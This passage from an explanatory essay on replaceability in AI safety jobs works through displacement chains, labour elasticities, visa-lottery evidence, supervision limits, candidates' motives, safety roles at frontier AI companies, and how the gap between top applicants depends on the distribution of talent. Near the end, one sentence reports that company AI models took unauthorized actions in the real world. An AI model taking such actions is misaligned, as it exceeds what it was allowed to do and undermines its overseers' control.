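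Estimating s and q separately would be a mistake, because both probably depend on how hard it is for organizations to fill posts. If many are struggling to fill them, B will find another job easily and will probably displace nobody by taking it. If good applicants far outnumber posts, she may not find one, and if she does, someone else will have wanted it. On the ladder, A adds about 457 if s = 0.9 and q = 0.1, but about 114 if s = 0.1 and q = 0.9. A candidate who can find out only one thing about the field might therefore ask whether its organizations have posts they can't fill.

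### Weaker jobs, waiting and work outside the field

The calculation treats B's next job as equally valuable to the field, but she may have to settle for something less important. Persky and colleagues allow for this in their vacancy chains. They suppose that each job in the chain pays a fraction d of the wage of the one above, so that a worker who moves up into a job paying w gains (1 − d)w. Adding up the gains along the chain gives

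(1 − d)w/(1 − ds).

They guess that d is between 0.8 and 0.9, which would make the total benefit to workers from a new job 20 to 40% of its wage. They wrote the paper partly to settle a dispute much like the one about replaceability. Analysts of local job-creation schemes often count the entire wage of each new job as a gain, while other economists count only how much more the worker earns than they otherwise would have. Counting the whole chain gives a figure between the two, because the worker who takes the new job leaves an opening for someone else.

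The same adjustment works for displacement. If each job in the chain is worth 80% of the one before, we can replace s in the formula with 0.8s, because a 20% loss of value at each step has the same effect as a 20% lower chance of finding a job. In the bottom row of the table, u falls from 409 to 281, and A adds 381 instead of 509.

Looking for work also takes time. If B needs six months to find her next job, she loses a quarter of the first two years, and the average value of her redeployment over those years falls from 409 to at most 307. The loss is larger if she displaces C, who then has to search too. Blum and colleagues distinguish entry-level jobs, which tend to open in batches when a new class graduates, from senior jobs, which open one at a time when somebody leaves or an employer creates a post. A runner-up for a senior role may therefore wait longer for a comparable one, however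 able she is.

The formula's remaining omission is what a displaced person does outside the field, where she may donate money or work on another serious problem. Leaving this out makes A's contribution look too small. Let e be the value of what she does there, minus the value of what someone else would have done in her place. If the number of slots in the field is fixed, each chain ends with someone leaving the field, so e counts once and A's total becomes g/(1 − s) + e. In the top row of the table, if that person donates $50,000 a year that nobody else would have given, A adds 250 instead of 200.

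The size of e depends partly on how much someone cares about other problems. Suppose B finds no other AI safety job and takes a pandemic prevention post that would otherwise have stayed empty. A funder who thinks that work is half as valuable as what she would have done in AI safety should set e at 200, so that A adds 300. A funder who thinks it is equally valuable should set e at 400 and credit A with the full 500, even though B has left AI safety permanently.

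## The view that organizations grow around good people

On the growth view, A often doesn't set off a displacement chain, because her own employer has room for one more person. Kuhn made this case from his experience in software and finance. He was arguing against people who excused jobs in harmful industries by saying that someone else would do the same harm. If he is right, people in useful jobs are also less replaceable than they seem.

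His first reason is threshold hiring, in which an employer takes everyone who clears a quality bar instead of filling a set number of positions. His example is Jane Street, a trading firm popular with people who earn to give. He described it as expanding as fast as it could find people able to do the work. If a good trader doesn't join a firm like that, it has one fewer trader, because nobody else is hired in her place.

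An economist might ask why a firm so short of staff doesn't spend more on recruiting. Kuhn agreed that it probably should. But he thought technical talent might be so scarce that even much higher pay would bring in few extra people, and that firms with high profit margins can survive a lot of inefficiency. In any case, a candidate has to plan around what employers do, even if it is irrational. He admitted that his evidence was highly anecdotal.

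His second reason is that even employers who don't hire this way usually hire somewhat more people when more are available. His third is that outsiders can rarely tell what would have happened without them. Workers don't know what others earn and firms can't judge applicants well, so he thought it nearly impossible to estimate a job's counterfactual value from general principles. He still accepted counterfactual reasoning itself, and allowed that a particular job might be replaceable.

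### Thresholds that move

In a comment on Kuhn's post, Paul Christiano, who later became a prominent AI safety researcher, agreed that many people in effective altruism made their reasoning worse by invoking replaceability, but asked what determined the hiring threshold. If each extra trader is worth a little less to the finance industry than the one before, firms should raise their bar as people enter the industry and lower it as they leave. Each firm would still seem to hire everyone good enough, but each hire would make it slightly harder for the next applicant to get a job in the industry.

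Suppose an AI safety organization hires anyone who would produce at least $200,000 of value a year. It hires both A, who produces $500,000, and B, who produces $400,000. Its managers now have less time to spare, so they raise the bar to $210,000 and later reject C, who would have produced $205,000. A has displaced C, but she still adds $295,000 a year, compared with $100,000 if she had displaced B. A rising bar keeps out people who would barely have qualified, so the loss is smaller than if A had beaten the runner-up to a single post.

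Christiano also doubted that uncertainty helps Kuhn's case. If nobody can tell how an employer will respond to one more applicant, he saw no reason to assume the employer will grow by one person. He would instead use the ordinary economic estimate, which is usually between no growth and one extra job.

### What one more willing worker adds

That estimate depends on two elasticities. Let eD be the percentage by which employers increase their staff when pay falls by 1%, and eS the percentage of workers who leave for other work when pay falls by 1%. Suppose a field employs L people and one more becomes willing to join. Pay drifts down by x%, which leads employers to create L·eD·x/100 extra jobs and L·eS·x/100 workers to leave. Pay settles when the extra jobs equal the newcomer minus the people who left:

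L·eD·x/100 = 1 − L·eS·x/100.

This gives L·x/100 = 1/(eD + eS), so total employment rises by

eD/(eD + eS).

This is the formula used to correct Todd's figure for doctors. The rest of the newcomer's job is work that someone else loses, so the chance q that she displaces another worker is eS/(eD + eS).

With fixed slots, employers create no jobs no matter how far pay falls, so eD is zero and employment doesn't rise. With threshold hiring, they would hire any number of qualified people at the current salary, so eD is infinite and employment rises by one.

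In a middle case, a field has 1,000 people, eD = 1.5 and eS = 0.5. Then L·x/100 is 0.5 and x is 0.05, so a salary of $100,000 falls by $50. Employers create 0.75 of a job and 0.25 of a worker leaves. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* explains such fractions as probabilities. Most employers ignore a tiny change in pay, but occasionally one is so close to creating a post that the change is enough to make it do so.

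The table shows what A adds, in thousands of dollars a year, for several invented pairs of elasticities. As before, A produces 500, B produces 400, and displaced people do nothing else of value.

| Case | eD | eS | Extra jobs | Value A adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed slots | 0 | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| Workers leave easily | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 200 |
| Equal elasticities | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 300 |
| Workers are reluctant to leave | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 400 |
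| Threshold hiring | Infinite | 1 | 1 | 500 |

Economists have measured few of these elasticities for particular industries, so 80,000 Hours had to guess. The post suggests fewer than 0.5 extra jobs in banking and consulting, where people can easily move to other work, and perhaps 0.5 to 1 in charities, where many workers care about the cause and would stay for lower pay. It puts the charity evaluator GiveWell close to 1, because GiveWell had said it struggled to find people who met its criteria. Todd, replying to Kuhn, gave a general range of 0.2 to 0.8, which would mean A adds between 180 and 420.

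AI safety's place in this range is uncertain. Its workers, like charity workers, are probably reluctant to leave, which raises the figure. But 80,000 Hours expects employers that need very specialized skills to respond less to changes in pay, which lowers the figure.

The model also assumes that pay adjusts. A nonprofit with a set salary scale won't cut salaries because one more good person applied. 80,000 Hours discusses a similar case, in which a minimum wage is too high for everyone who wants a job to find one, and concludes that an additional worker may not create a job there. If AI safety organizations already have more qualified applicants than posts at the salaries they offer, an additional applicant may not create a job there either.

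### Christiano's labour-market argument

Christiano's own January 2013 post, also titled *Replaceability*, like Kaufman's, is less favourable to the growth view than Kuhn's post. He estimated the effect of taking a job in several increasingly careful ways. Using supply and demand, he argued that the elasticity of labour supply (eS) is very large in most industries, because workers whose pay falls can take better-paid jobs elsewhere. If eS is 9 and the elasticity of demand (eD) is 1, for example, a newcomer adds only a tenth of a job to her industry.

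The people she displaces move to other industries and displace others there. Christiano reasoned that the economy still gains a worker, but that her choice of job hardly affects what extra work gets done. That depends on what employers, governments and philanthropists are paying for at the margin. Someone who becomes a teacher might therefore add a little accounting and a little software to the economy.

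Christiano then allowed for people who care about more than pay. Someone who takes a job partly for its effects on the world slightly increases the workforce's willingness to do that kind of work, so a little more of it gets done. If her values are so unusual that nobody else would consider the job, the displacement argument fails and she adds a whole job. He wasn't confident in any of this and asked economists to correct him.

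AI safety differs from his typical industry if people who miss out on a job there won't readily switch to something else. In that case, the elasticity of labor supply (eS) is small, and one more person makes the field larger, provided that employers can respond. Predicting how a particular organization would respond to a good applicant requires evidence about employers, which this argument doesn't provide.

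### What happened to firms that won a visa lottery

The American H-1B visa lets employers hire foreign graduates for skilled jobs. In some years employers applied for more visas than the annual cap allowed, so the government allocated them by lottery. This created something close to an experiment, and economists have compared employers that won, and could hire the person they wanted, with those that lost and couldn't hire that person on an H-1B.

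In *The Impact of Immigration on Firms and Workers*, Mahajan, Morales and colleagues (2025) studied about 20,000 firms that entered the 2007 lottery. They estimate that each additional win raised a firm's employment by 0.83 workers, and that the effect lasted at least five years. Firms with fewer than ten employees grew by one worker for each win, and larger firms grew by much less. The researchers suggest that small firms may have more trouble finding someone else when they lose.

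Most of the increase of 0.83 came from workers without degrees, whom the visa was not meant for, so it does not imply a q of 0.17. The winning firms seem to have grown around their skilled recruits by hiring people for other jobs. Each win added only about 0.3 college-educated immigrants, perhaps because some losing firms hired immigrants by other routes and some winners' recruits went elsewhere.

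Doran, Gelber and Isen reached the opposite conclusion using data from earlier lotteries in *The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration Policy on Firms* (2014). They found that one additional visa pushed out about 1.5 other workers, which would leave the firm smaller than if it had lost the lottery. Comparing the two studies, the Congressional Research Service's *Measuring the Impacts of the H-1B Visa Program on U.S. Labor Markets* (2025) notes that the earlier lotteries involved only about 2,750 employers. These were larger than the typical H-1B employer, and most had already obtained other H-1B workers that year. Doran and colleagues also assumed that each win brought in one additional H-1B worker, while Mahajan and colleagues had to infer from other paperwork which firms had lost.

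Mahajan and colleagues later got similar results from the 2020 lotteries, for which they had direct records of the losers. That is a reason to give their findings more weight, at least for small organizations. But they point out that firms in the programme say they can't find qualified American workers, so these employers may be unusually close to threshold hiring. Neither study measures what happened at other firms, so a small employer's growth may have partly displaced growth elsewhere.

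### Posts that bend

Lazear, Shaw and Stanton (2015), in *Who Gets Hired?*, model firms whose size can vary only within limits. Each firm has one difficult job and one easy one. If two very able people apply, the better one gets the difficult job and the other gets "bumped" into the easy one, where she is less productive. If neither applicant could do the difficult job, the firm may hire only one of them, and the other stays unemployed.

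An AI safety organization might likewise hire A to lead a team and offer B an ordinary research post that would otherwise have stayed empty. If A produces 500 as leader, and B would have produced 400 as leader but produces 250 as a researcher, A adds 500 − (400 − 250) = 350. The model also predicts more vacancies in difficult jobs, because able people can do easy jobs but less able people can't do difficult ones. Lazear and colleagues found support for their predictions in four data sets.

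Employers can also design a job for a particular person. Miner and Akinsanmi (2016), in *Idiosyncratic Jobs, Organizational Transformation, and Career Mobility*, discuss jobs whose formal duties match the abilities or interests of an existing employee or a potential hire. Nobody else competes for such a job, but its salary could have paid for a different post. If the organization would have spent the money that way, the person in the job should be compared with the person it would have hired for that post.

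Some employers have much less freedom to add jobs. The economists David Card and Giovanni Peri, whom the Mercatus Center quotes in a discussion of skilled immigration, describe the number of positions at top academic institutions as "relatively rigid" and expect strong displacement there. An AI safety researcher who wins a permanent post at a leading university has therefore probably taken one of a fixed number of posts, even if she later raises money and hires her own group.

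### What AI safety employers told MATS Research

The interviews that MATS Research held in late 2025 give the most direct evidence on whether AI safety organizations can make room for good people. John Teichman conducted all 23 and wrote the report. MATS Research used its own knowledge of the field to choose the organizations, which included AI companies, nonprofits, for-profit safety companies, think tanks, government bodies and funders. It interviewed fewer people in governance than in technical work. The report synthesizes impressions and gives almost no counts, so we can't tell how many interviewees held a particular opinion.

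Interviewees described many talented junior researchers entering the field and too few senior people to supervise them. Each senior researcher can mentor only a limited number before the mentoring gets worse. An organization's absorptive capacity, meaning how many new people it can supervise and use well, may therefore be much smaller than the number it can afford to hire. This could help explain why an employer that values its hires very highly still hires slowly.

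Organizations responded by becoming extremely selective. They looked for people who needed little supervision, could choose their own research directions and would be useful at once. They relied most on having worked with a candidate or on a recommendation from a trusted colleague, because a bad hire would waste scarce supervision.

MATS trains junior researchers, so it has an interest in some of the report's conclusions, such as the importance of training programmes as a route into jobs. But it has no obvious reason to understate how many of its trainees employers can hire.

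An extremely selective organization may be hiring everyone who clears a very high bar rather than filling a fixed number of slots. Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what people in the field had published about hiring, reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Yet many also take fewer people than they have capacity for, according to her own, then unpublished, research. Someone who clears the bar at a programme with empty places displaces nobody, even if it rejected thousands of others, so candidates who judge how replaceable they are by the number of applicants can be badly wrong. Zurek also warns that even the best assessments predict job performance only moderately well, so some of those rejected might have done just as well.

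The growth view fits less well for some of the larger organizations in the MATS interviews. They had the capacity to grow, but internal headcount rules prevented it.

### A supervisor and three juniors

If supervision limits hiring, a junior hire fills a place, while a senior hire can create several. Suppose an organization has plenty of money, each of its senior researchers can supervise three juniors, and only one junior place is open. A candidate who would produce $150,000 of value a year takes it, and the runner-up, who would have produced $130,000, does nothing for AI safety. The successful candidate therefore adds $20,000 a year.

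Now suppose the organization finds another senior researcher, who would produce $300,000 of her own work while supervising three juniors. It can fill three new places with people who would each produce $130,000 and would otherwise have done nothing for safety. She adds

300 + 3 × 130 = 690

thousand dollars a year, more than twice the value of her own research. If the three juniors would each have done $50,000 of good elsewhere, she adds 540.

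This difference depends on a shortage of supervisors. If the organization had turned away a second senior researcher who could also have supervised three people and would have produced $250,000 of her own work, the juniors would have had places anyway, so the researcher it hired adds only $50,000. The field also gains little if the new hire leaves another safety organization where she was supervising three juniors, because places may disappear there. She creates the most places if she comes from outside the field or from a job in which she wasn't supervising anyone.

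The ratio of three juniors to each supervisor is an assumption, but a plausible one. MATS's job advertisement *Program Talent Manager* mentions future groups of at least 100 fellows and 50 mentors, about two fellows per mentor. Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026. If 2,000 of them took junior posts in the field, they would need about 670 supervisors at three juniors each, more than the roughly 600 technical staff in the 2025 estimate given earlier.

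Juniors also become supervisors. If one in three is ready to supervise after two years, ten supervisors with 30 juniors become 20 supervisors with room for 60. Hiring a junior therefore helps the field grow later, although the runner-up might have become a supervisor too. Her contribution to this growth is the difference between her chance of becoming a good supervisor and the runner-up's. Someone likely to become a good supervisor may be worth hiring over a candidate who would produce slightly more at first.

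Growth can depend on operations as well as research supervision. Zurek suggests that a good head of operations may let an organization hire several more researchers, because someone has to run the hiring and manage the systems a larger staff needs. She also reports that Longview Philanthropy went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and that Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team tripled in the same time. She guesses that faster growth might have lowered quality, though neither funder had said so. If she is right, a hire who displaces someone this year may not do so next year, when the organization has adjusted to its growth and has room for both.

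AI may change how many junior places a supervisor creates. The people MATS Research interviewed expected demand for junior technical execution work, such as running experiments others have designed, to fall within two to five years. They also reported that senior engineers got more from AI tools, because they could spot badly designed code that juniors accepted without question. If a senior researcher soon works with several AI agents and one junior, she may produce more but create fewer places for others. These are forecasts, and according to a reply to a reader's question, MATS hadn't formally checked how well the predictions in a similar 2024 report had held up.

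### When the runner-up already works there

An organization can also respond to a shortage without hiring anyone. On August 31, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Fortune (2026) reported that the moves began in April. Some researchers also moved from model training to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. The transfers were temporary. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had returned by early summer.

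Moving 150 people at once is a large effort compared with the 253 Anthropic postings that Zurek counted over three years. It suggests that a big AI company's leaders can quickly expand its security work by reassigning people who already know its systems. The companies also fill implementation roles mostly from inside.

An outside security engineer who joins such a company may therefore have no outside runner-up. Without her, the company might have moved a product engineer into the role, so vB is what he would have produced there. If he would have done $400,000 of security work to her $500,000, and his product work does nothing for safety, she adds $100,000. If someone thinks faster product development makes AI more dangerous and values his product work at minus $50,000 a year, her contribution falls to $50,000, because hiring her keeps him on that work. But if the company would have kept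 him on product work anyway and left the security job undone, she adds the full $500,000.

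## The view that the runner-up's motives decide the matter

The product engineer's effect on AI safety depended on which work his managers gave him. In many safety jobs, though, people choose much of their own work, so their motives can affect the results as much as their skill. On the motives view, two equally able candidates can differ a great deal in value because one cares more about safety.

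An evaluator, for instance, tests AI models for dangerous abilities before a company releases them. Much of her work follows a set procedure, but she may also help decide which risks to test for, when to object to a release and which results to publish. If she doesn't care much about the risks, she might choose tests that are easy to run or that would make a good paper. Her manager may never notice that a test is missing if nobody thought of it.

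### An evaluations job with room for judgment

Suppose prescribed tests make up 70% of an evaluations job and the evaluator decides how to spend the rest of her time. A and B are equally skilled, and each would produce $350,000 of value a year on the prescribed tests. A cares about reducing risks from AI and would produce another $150,000 in her discretionary time. B mainly wants an interesting job and would produce only $50,000 in hers. Despite this threefold difference, B's total of $400,000 would be 80% of A's $500,000. If only 5% of the job were discretionary, the same threefold difference would leave a gap of about $17,000 between them, instead of $100,000.

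This may understate the importance of motives, because it treats the two parts of the job as separate. If the evaluator's choices determine which tests she later runs, B could run every test as well as A and still learn less from them. If B's choices halve the value of her routine testing, she produces $175,000 + $50,000 = $225,000, and the gap grows from $100,000 to $275,000.

### How motivation counts twice

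B's motivation also affects what she does if A gets the job. An indifferent B may help make AI systems more capable, which could leave less time to make them safe. The table shows what A adds in four invented cases, in thousands of dollars a year. The cases assume that the slot is fixed, that A would otherwise do nothing of value, and that a committed B would do the job as well as A.

| Runner-up | Value in the role (vB) | Value of redeployment (uB) | Value A adds |
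|---|---|---|---|
| Committed, finds other safety work | 500 | 300 | 300 |
| Committed, finds no safety work | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Indifferent, takes an unrelated job | 400 | 0 | 100 |
| Indifferent, speeds up AI capabilities | 400 | −100 | 0 |

In the bottom row, A does the job better than B, but if she takes it, B takes work that does $100,000 of harm. If the capabilities team would otherwise have hired an equally good engineer, the harm B adds should be close to zero, and A adds about 100.

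We can work out when a more committed runner-up makes A more valuable. Let m be B's motivation, from 0 if she is indifferent to 1 if she is as committed as A. Her value in the role is 400 + 100m. Let her redeployment be worth u0 when m is 0 and u1 when m is 1, and suppose it changes steadily in between. Then A adds

500 − (400 + 100m) + u0 + (u1 − u0)m = 100 + u0 + (u1 − u0 − 100)m.

This rises with m only if u1 − u0 is more than 100, meaning that B's commitment makes more difference in whatever she does next than it would have made in this job. That is likely if she can find another post where she makes many decisions using her own judgment, and unlikely if she can't find safety work at all.

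### Should employers prefer people who would otherwise do little good?

Employers can make a similar calculation when choosing between applicants. In *Altruistic organizations should consider counterfactuals*, Michael Dickens argued that an employer should ask what an applicant would do if rejected, and count any good she would do elsewhere as a reason not to hire her. His example was GiveWell, which hired some analysts who might otherwise have gone into consulting. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, likewise hired researchers who might otherwise have worked on relatively unimportant mathematics at universities. These people did far more good than they would have done otherwise, while a committed altruist, if rejected, might have found other work that was almost as useful.

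Suppose A could produce $300,000 of value a year in another safety job, and B would do nothing useful elsewhere. If the evaluations organization hires A, the two of them together produce $500,000 a year. If it hires B, they produce $700,000, with $400,000 from B and $300,000 from A. The organization should therefore hire B, even though A would do the job better.

Dickens made two exceptions. The first is when the employer has no other applicant worth hiring, or could find one only with a large investment. The second is when the altruistic applicant is so much better at the job that she is worth hiring anyway. He expected his argument to leave the overwhelming majority of hiring decisions unchanged.

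Dickens makes a slip in wording the second exception. He says that the difference between the two applicants must exceed the difference between the altruist's value in this job and her value elsewhere, but his own algebra implies that it must exceed her entire value elsewhere. Suppose B would produce only 225 because she chooses poor tests. A is then better by 275, which is more than 500 − 300 = 200, so Dickens's wording favors A. But hiring B frees A to produce 300 elsewhere, for a total of 525, slightly more than the 500 from hiring A.

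Readers of the post replied that employees whose aims differ from their employer's can do damage that is hard to see. An analyst might leave out a consideration that would make three months of her work irrelevant. An employer can guard against this by supervising her more closely, but good supervisors are scarce. Suppose B takes up two supervised places instead of one, which keeps out a junior who would have produced $130,000. In thousands of dollars, hiring B is then worth 400 − 130 + 300 = 570, still more than hiring A. If B also chooses poor tests, the total falls to 225 − 130 + 300 = 395, and the organization should hire A. The need for oversight can therefore reverse Dickens's conclusion, but mainly in jobs where motives already matter a lot.

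It is also hard to tell how committed an applicant is. Someone who has read enough about AI safety can learn what to say at an interview, and recruiters may struggle to distinguish a very committed person from a fairly committed one. Dickens's approach also requires recruiters to predict what an applicant would do if they turned her down. If employers began to favor applicants with no other plans to do good, committed applicants would have a reason to hide theirs.

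The discussion of his post produced a compromise, which is to hire people who share the organization's aims but would otherwise pursue them less effectively. An animal charity might choose someone who would otherwise work at a local shelter. An AI safety organization might choose an engineer who worries about AI but has no other way into the field. She would need less supervision than someone indifferent to the risks, and she would not do something equally useful if she were rejected.

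### Pay and the motives of applicants

An employer can't easily observe motives, but the salaries it offers may affect who applies. When pay at effective altruism organizations rose, some people in the movement worried that it would attract applicants who cared less about doing good. One proposal was to pay up to 80% of the market rate, with a lower percentage for the highest-paid jobs. Higher pay might also put off committed applicants, who could reason that they aren't needed because a well-paid job will attract other good candidates.

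Critics replied that willingness to accept low pay is a poor test of commitment. Many people at ordinary charities work for little without sharing a particular organization's priorities, and some very committed people won't take a large pay cut. Lucius Caviola's research on the general population gives this some support. He and his colleagues measured how willing people were to give up resources for others, including distant strangers, and how much they wanted to help in the most effective way. The correlation between the two was about 0.24, where 1 is a perfect correlation. That is respectable by the standards of personality psychology, but weak for an employer trying to infer one trait from the other. The researchers chose their questions partly because the answers predicted interest in effective altruism, which may have distorted the correlation. A survey of the public also can't show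 how a higher salary would change who applies for an AI safety job.

Some evidence suggests that safety commitments attract people even when pay is high. Fortune (2024) reported that experienced AI researchers and engineers had received packages as high as $10 million. It also reported that Jan Leike, who had led safety research at OpenAI, moved to Anthropic to do much the same job. But Leike already worked in safety, so his move is little evidence of what would happen to the rest of the applicants if an employer raised its salaries.

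Pay can also change people's motives after they take a job. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated August 2024) warns of "golden handcuffs", meaning pay so high that people stay longer than they think they should. Companies often reward employees who stay for several years, and those who own shares lose money if safety measures hurt the business. An applicant may therefore care more about safety than the runner-up when she starts, but less a few years later.

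If higher pay does attract people who care less about safety, the runner-up for a job at an AI company will tend to be less committed than the runner-up at a government institute, which usually can't match the salary. A committed person might then make more of a difference at the company, if the job gives her real choices.

### Safety jobs at AI companies

People in AI safety disagree about whether those jobs give her real choices. In July 2024, Raemon argued in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* that OpenAI no longer deserved help with recruitment. The company had promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on how to control AI systems far more capable than people. According to Raemon, it provided far less and disbanded the team when Leike left.

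A commenter called JackM replied that OpenAI would fill its jobs with or without the listings. JackM argued that without them, the people it hired would probably be just as talented, since there are so many good machine learning researchers, but they would care less about safety. Conor Barnes, who ran the job board, said it now listed only OpenAI's information security and direct safety roles. He thought security work was useful even at a reckless company, because everyone is better off if competitors can't steal its models.

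Raemon doubted that caring about safety was enough. To do good at OpenAI, a person would have to keep her own judgment under social pressure and still strike useful bargains with the company's leaders. Raemon guessed that only about one in 200 people in effective altruism could realistically manage this, and that they wouldn't need a job board to find the work. Raemon expected a typical hire from among the others to do slight harm, because being hired suggests that she is a little better at the job than the next candidate, and OpenAI was good at directing able people into work that made its models more capable.

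Suppose the runner-up's work in such a post does $200,000 of good for safety a year and $250,000 of harm by speeding up AI development. A hire who is 10% better at everything does $220,000 of good and $275,000 of harm. She leaves the world $5,000 worse off than the runner-up would have, which fits Raemon's "slightly harmful". But if she can choose projects that do $300,000 of good for the same $275,000 of harm, she leaves it $75,000 better off than the runner-up would have. JackM's argument therefore works only if her motives change the work itself, and Raemon objects that they usually won't.

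A job title alone doesn't show how much freedom she would have. Raemon thought there was a 60% chance that one advertised alignment job was closer to capabilities work. Barnes thought the team's description showed otherwise, but said he would reconsider if a team published no relevant safety research within about a year. In August, 80,000 Hours strengthened the warnings on its listings but kept listing the jobs. Kaufman accepted that anyone able to do much good in OpenAI's safety roles would almost certainly know about them already. He thought listing them had little value but did little harm.

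In its own review, 80,000 Hours rejects replaceability as a defence of harmful jobs at these companies, much as Todd did in 2015, and adds that the companies' high salaries and fast hiring suggest a shortage of talent. But it considers some safety roles among the most valuable jobs available. It says they suit people who understand the risks well, think for themselves, resist social pressure and are ready to leave, and that social skills also matter if the job's impact depends on persuading others. Raemon considered much the same qualities rare, so the two sides disagree more about how many people have them than about whether they matter.

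### The arguments in 2025 and 2026

In *So You Want to Work at a Frontier AI Lab* (June 2025), which MIRI also published, Rogero criticized the argument that a safety-minded engineer should take a job because the alternative would be worse. He wrote that the argument assumes she won't do more than another engineer to advance capabilities, will do more for safety, and has no better way to help from outside. He allowed that the first assumption might be true, but doubted the second because companies face strong pressure to turn safety research into better products. He thought the third was plainly wrong because policy work was urgent and neglected.

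The first two assumptions are compatible, because an engineer may write code no better than the next candidate's but choose different safety projects. If her manager chooses the projects, however, the second assumption loses much of its support.

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith took a more favorable view. He was leaving Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, to help design the character of Anthropic's AI model, Claude, and the document that sets out how it should behave. He thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm, but that it could be right to work on safety even at a company that did net harm. He also arranged to write about AI without the company's approval, except about his own work there, and planned to manage his finances so that he could leave.

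His new job involved a lot of judgment, and he thought his background suited it especially well, so on the motives view the gap between him and most other candidates should be large. But he also took seriously the worry that Anthropic was already absorbing too much of the field's safety talent. If many committed people want to work there, the runner-up for a safety role may be as motivated as the person who gets it, which would narrow the gap.

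A resignation in 2026 supports the view that motivated employees can't easily change a company's direction. In February, CNN (2026) reported that Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, had resigned. He didn't explain his decision, but wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Anthropic responded that he had not been in charge of its broader safeguards.

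In September, Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training methods at OpenAI and then Anthropic, also resigned. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reported his view that Anthropic's staff understood the dangers but were still caught in a race. Two of the company's safety leads, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed with parts of what he said. Hubinger added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Marks wrote that more senior employees of AI companies worried more, but that the companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

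If Marks is right, the runner-up at such a company may be worried about AI too, and her worry may not change much about what the company does. But he and Hubinger publicly criticized their employer's prospects while still working there, and an indifferent person in either job would have had little reason to do that. Nolan also reports that more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter in July calling for tools to slow automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic later paused some training, partly in response to such concerns. But their models had also taken unauthorized actions in the real world, so it is hard to know how much the employees' views contributed.

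Coxon asked other researchers whether they should keep working because "it's happening anyway". When a committed person resigns, her successor may care less than she did. If A left the evaluations job to the indifferent B, who gave up an unrelated job to take it, the field would lose $100,000 of value a year. To justify leaving, A would have to do more good than that in her next job or by speaking freely. Coxon worked on training rather than safety, so his employer probably lost less of this kind of judgment when he left. His departure may also have slowed its research a little if his successor was less able.

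## How far apart the best candidates are

The worked case assumes that B would produce 80% of what A does. According to the early replaceability argument, a large pool of applicants should push that figure close to 100%. Large pools are now common in AI safety. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to MATS's training programme rose about twentyfold in three years. But the gap between the top two candidates also depends on how talent is distributed, and under some distributions extra applicants widen it.

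### One place and many applicants

Suppose each applicant's output is an independent draw from the same distribution, and the employer can see exactly how much each would produce. Given the second-best applicant's output, the best applicant's output is a random draw from the part of the distribution above that level. The expected gap between the two is therefore the average amount by which outputs above that level exceed it.

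In a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, people above a high level are mostly only just above it. A larger pool raises the second-best candidate's level, so the gap shrinks. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives an exact formula for the expected value of the r-th best of n draws:

E(r, n) = n!/[(r − 1)!(n − r)!] × ∫ x(1 − Φ(x))^(r−1) Φ(x)^(n−r) φ(x) dx

Here φ is the height of the bell curve at x and Φ is the share of people below x. The unit is the standard deviation, and about two-thirds of people are within one of the average. With 100 applicants, the formula puts the best 2.51 standard deviations above the average and the second-best 2.15, a gap of 0.36. The gap is 0.54 with ten applicants and 0.29 with 1,000. As a check, Cook (2026), in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, puts the best and worst of 100 draws 5.015 standard deviations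 apart, and half of that is 2.51.

If applicants' output follows an exponential distribution, the share who meet a standard falls by the same proportion each time the standard rises by a fixed amount. Applicants who meet any given standard exceed it by the same amount on average, which equals the average output of all applicants. The average gap between the best two candidates therefore stays the same however many people apply.

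The Fréchet distribution has a heavy tail, which gets heavier as its shape parameter, α, gets smaller. Near the top, doubling the required output divides the share of people who can meet it by 2^α. If α is 3, an eighth as many people can produce twice as much. The expected gap between the best and second-best candidates grows with the size of the pool and is about 1/α of the best candidate's expected output.

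That fraction follows from two formulas in Gabaix, Laibson and colleagues (2016), *The Impact of Competition on Prices with Numerous Firms*. They wanted to know why prices can stay well above costs when many firms compete. A firm whose product suits a customer best can charge extra for its advantage over the next-best product, so they needed the expected gap between the first and second of n draws. Let x be the level that one person in n exceeds, and f(x) the density of people at that level. For large n,

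expected gap ≈ c/[n·f(x)] and expected best ≈ c·x,

where c is the same constant in both. Dividing the first by the second gives 1/[n·x·f(x)]. For a Fréchet distribution, x is about n^(1/α) and f(x) is about α·n^(−1−1/α), so n·x·f(x) is α and the ratio is 1/α.

The table compares four distributions in which the average applicant would produce $100,000 of value a year. In the uniform distribution, every output between zero and $200,000 is equally likely, and no one can produce more. The normal distribution has a standard deviation of $50,000, and the Fréchet distribution has a shape of 3. Each cell gives the best candidate's expected output in thousands of dollars, followed by the gap between the best and second-best candidates.

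| Distribution | 10 applicants | 100 applicants | 1,000 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 182, gap 18 | 198, gap 2 | 200, gap 0.2 |
| Normal | 177, gap 27 | 225, gap 18 | 262, gap 14 |
| Exponential | 293, gap 100 | 519, gap 100 | 749, gap 100 |
| Fréchet | 215, gap 74 | 464, gap 155 | 1,000, gap 333 |

The idea that competition makes the top two candidates nearly equal fits the uniform row best. A uniform distribution might describe how well candidates run the prescribed tests in an evaluations job, where the best anyone can do is run every test correctly. The idea fits the normal row less well, because having a hundred times as many applicants only halves the gap.

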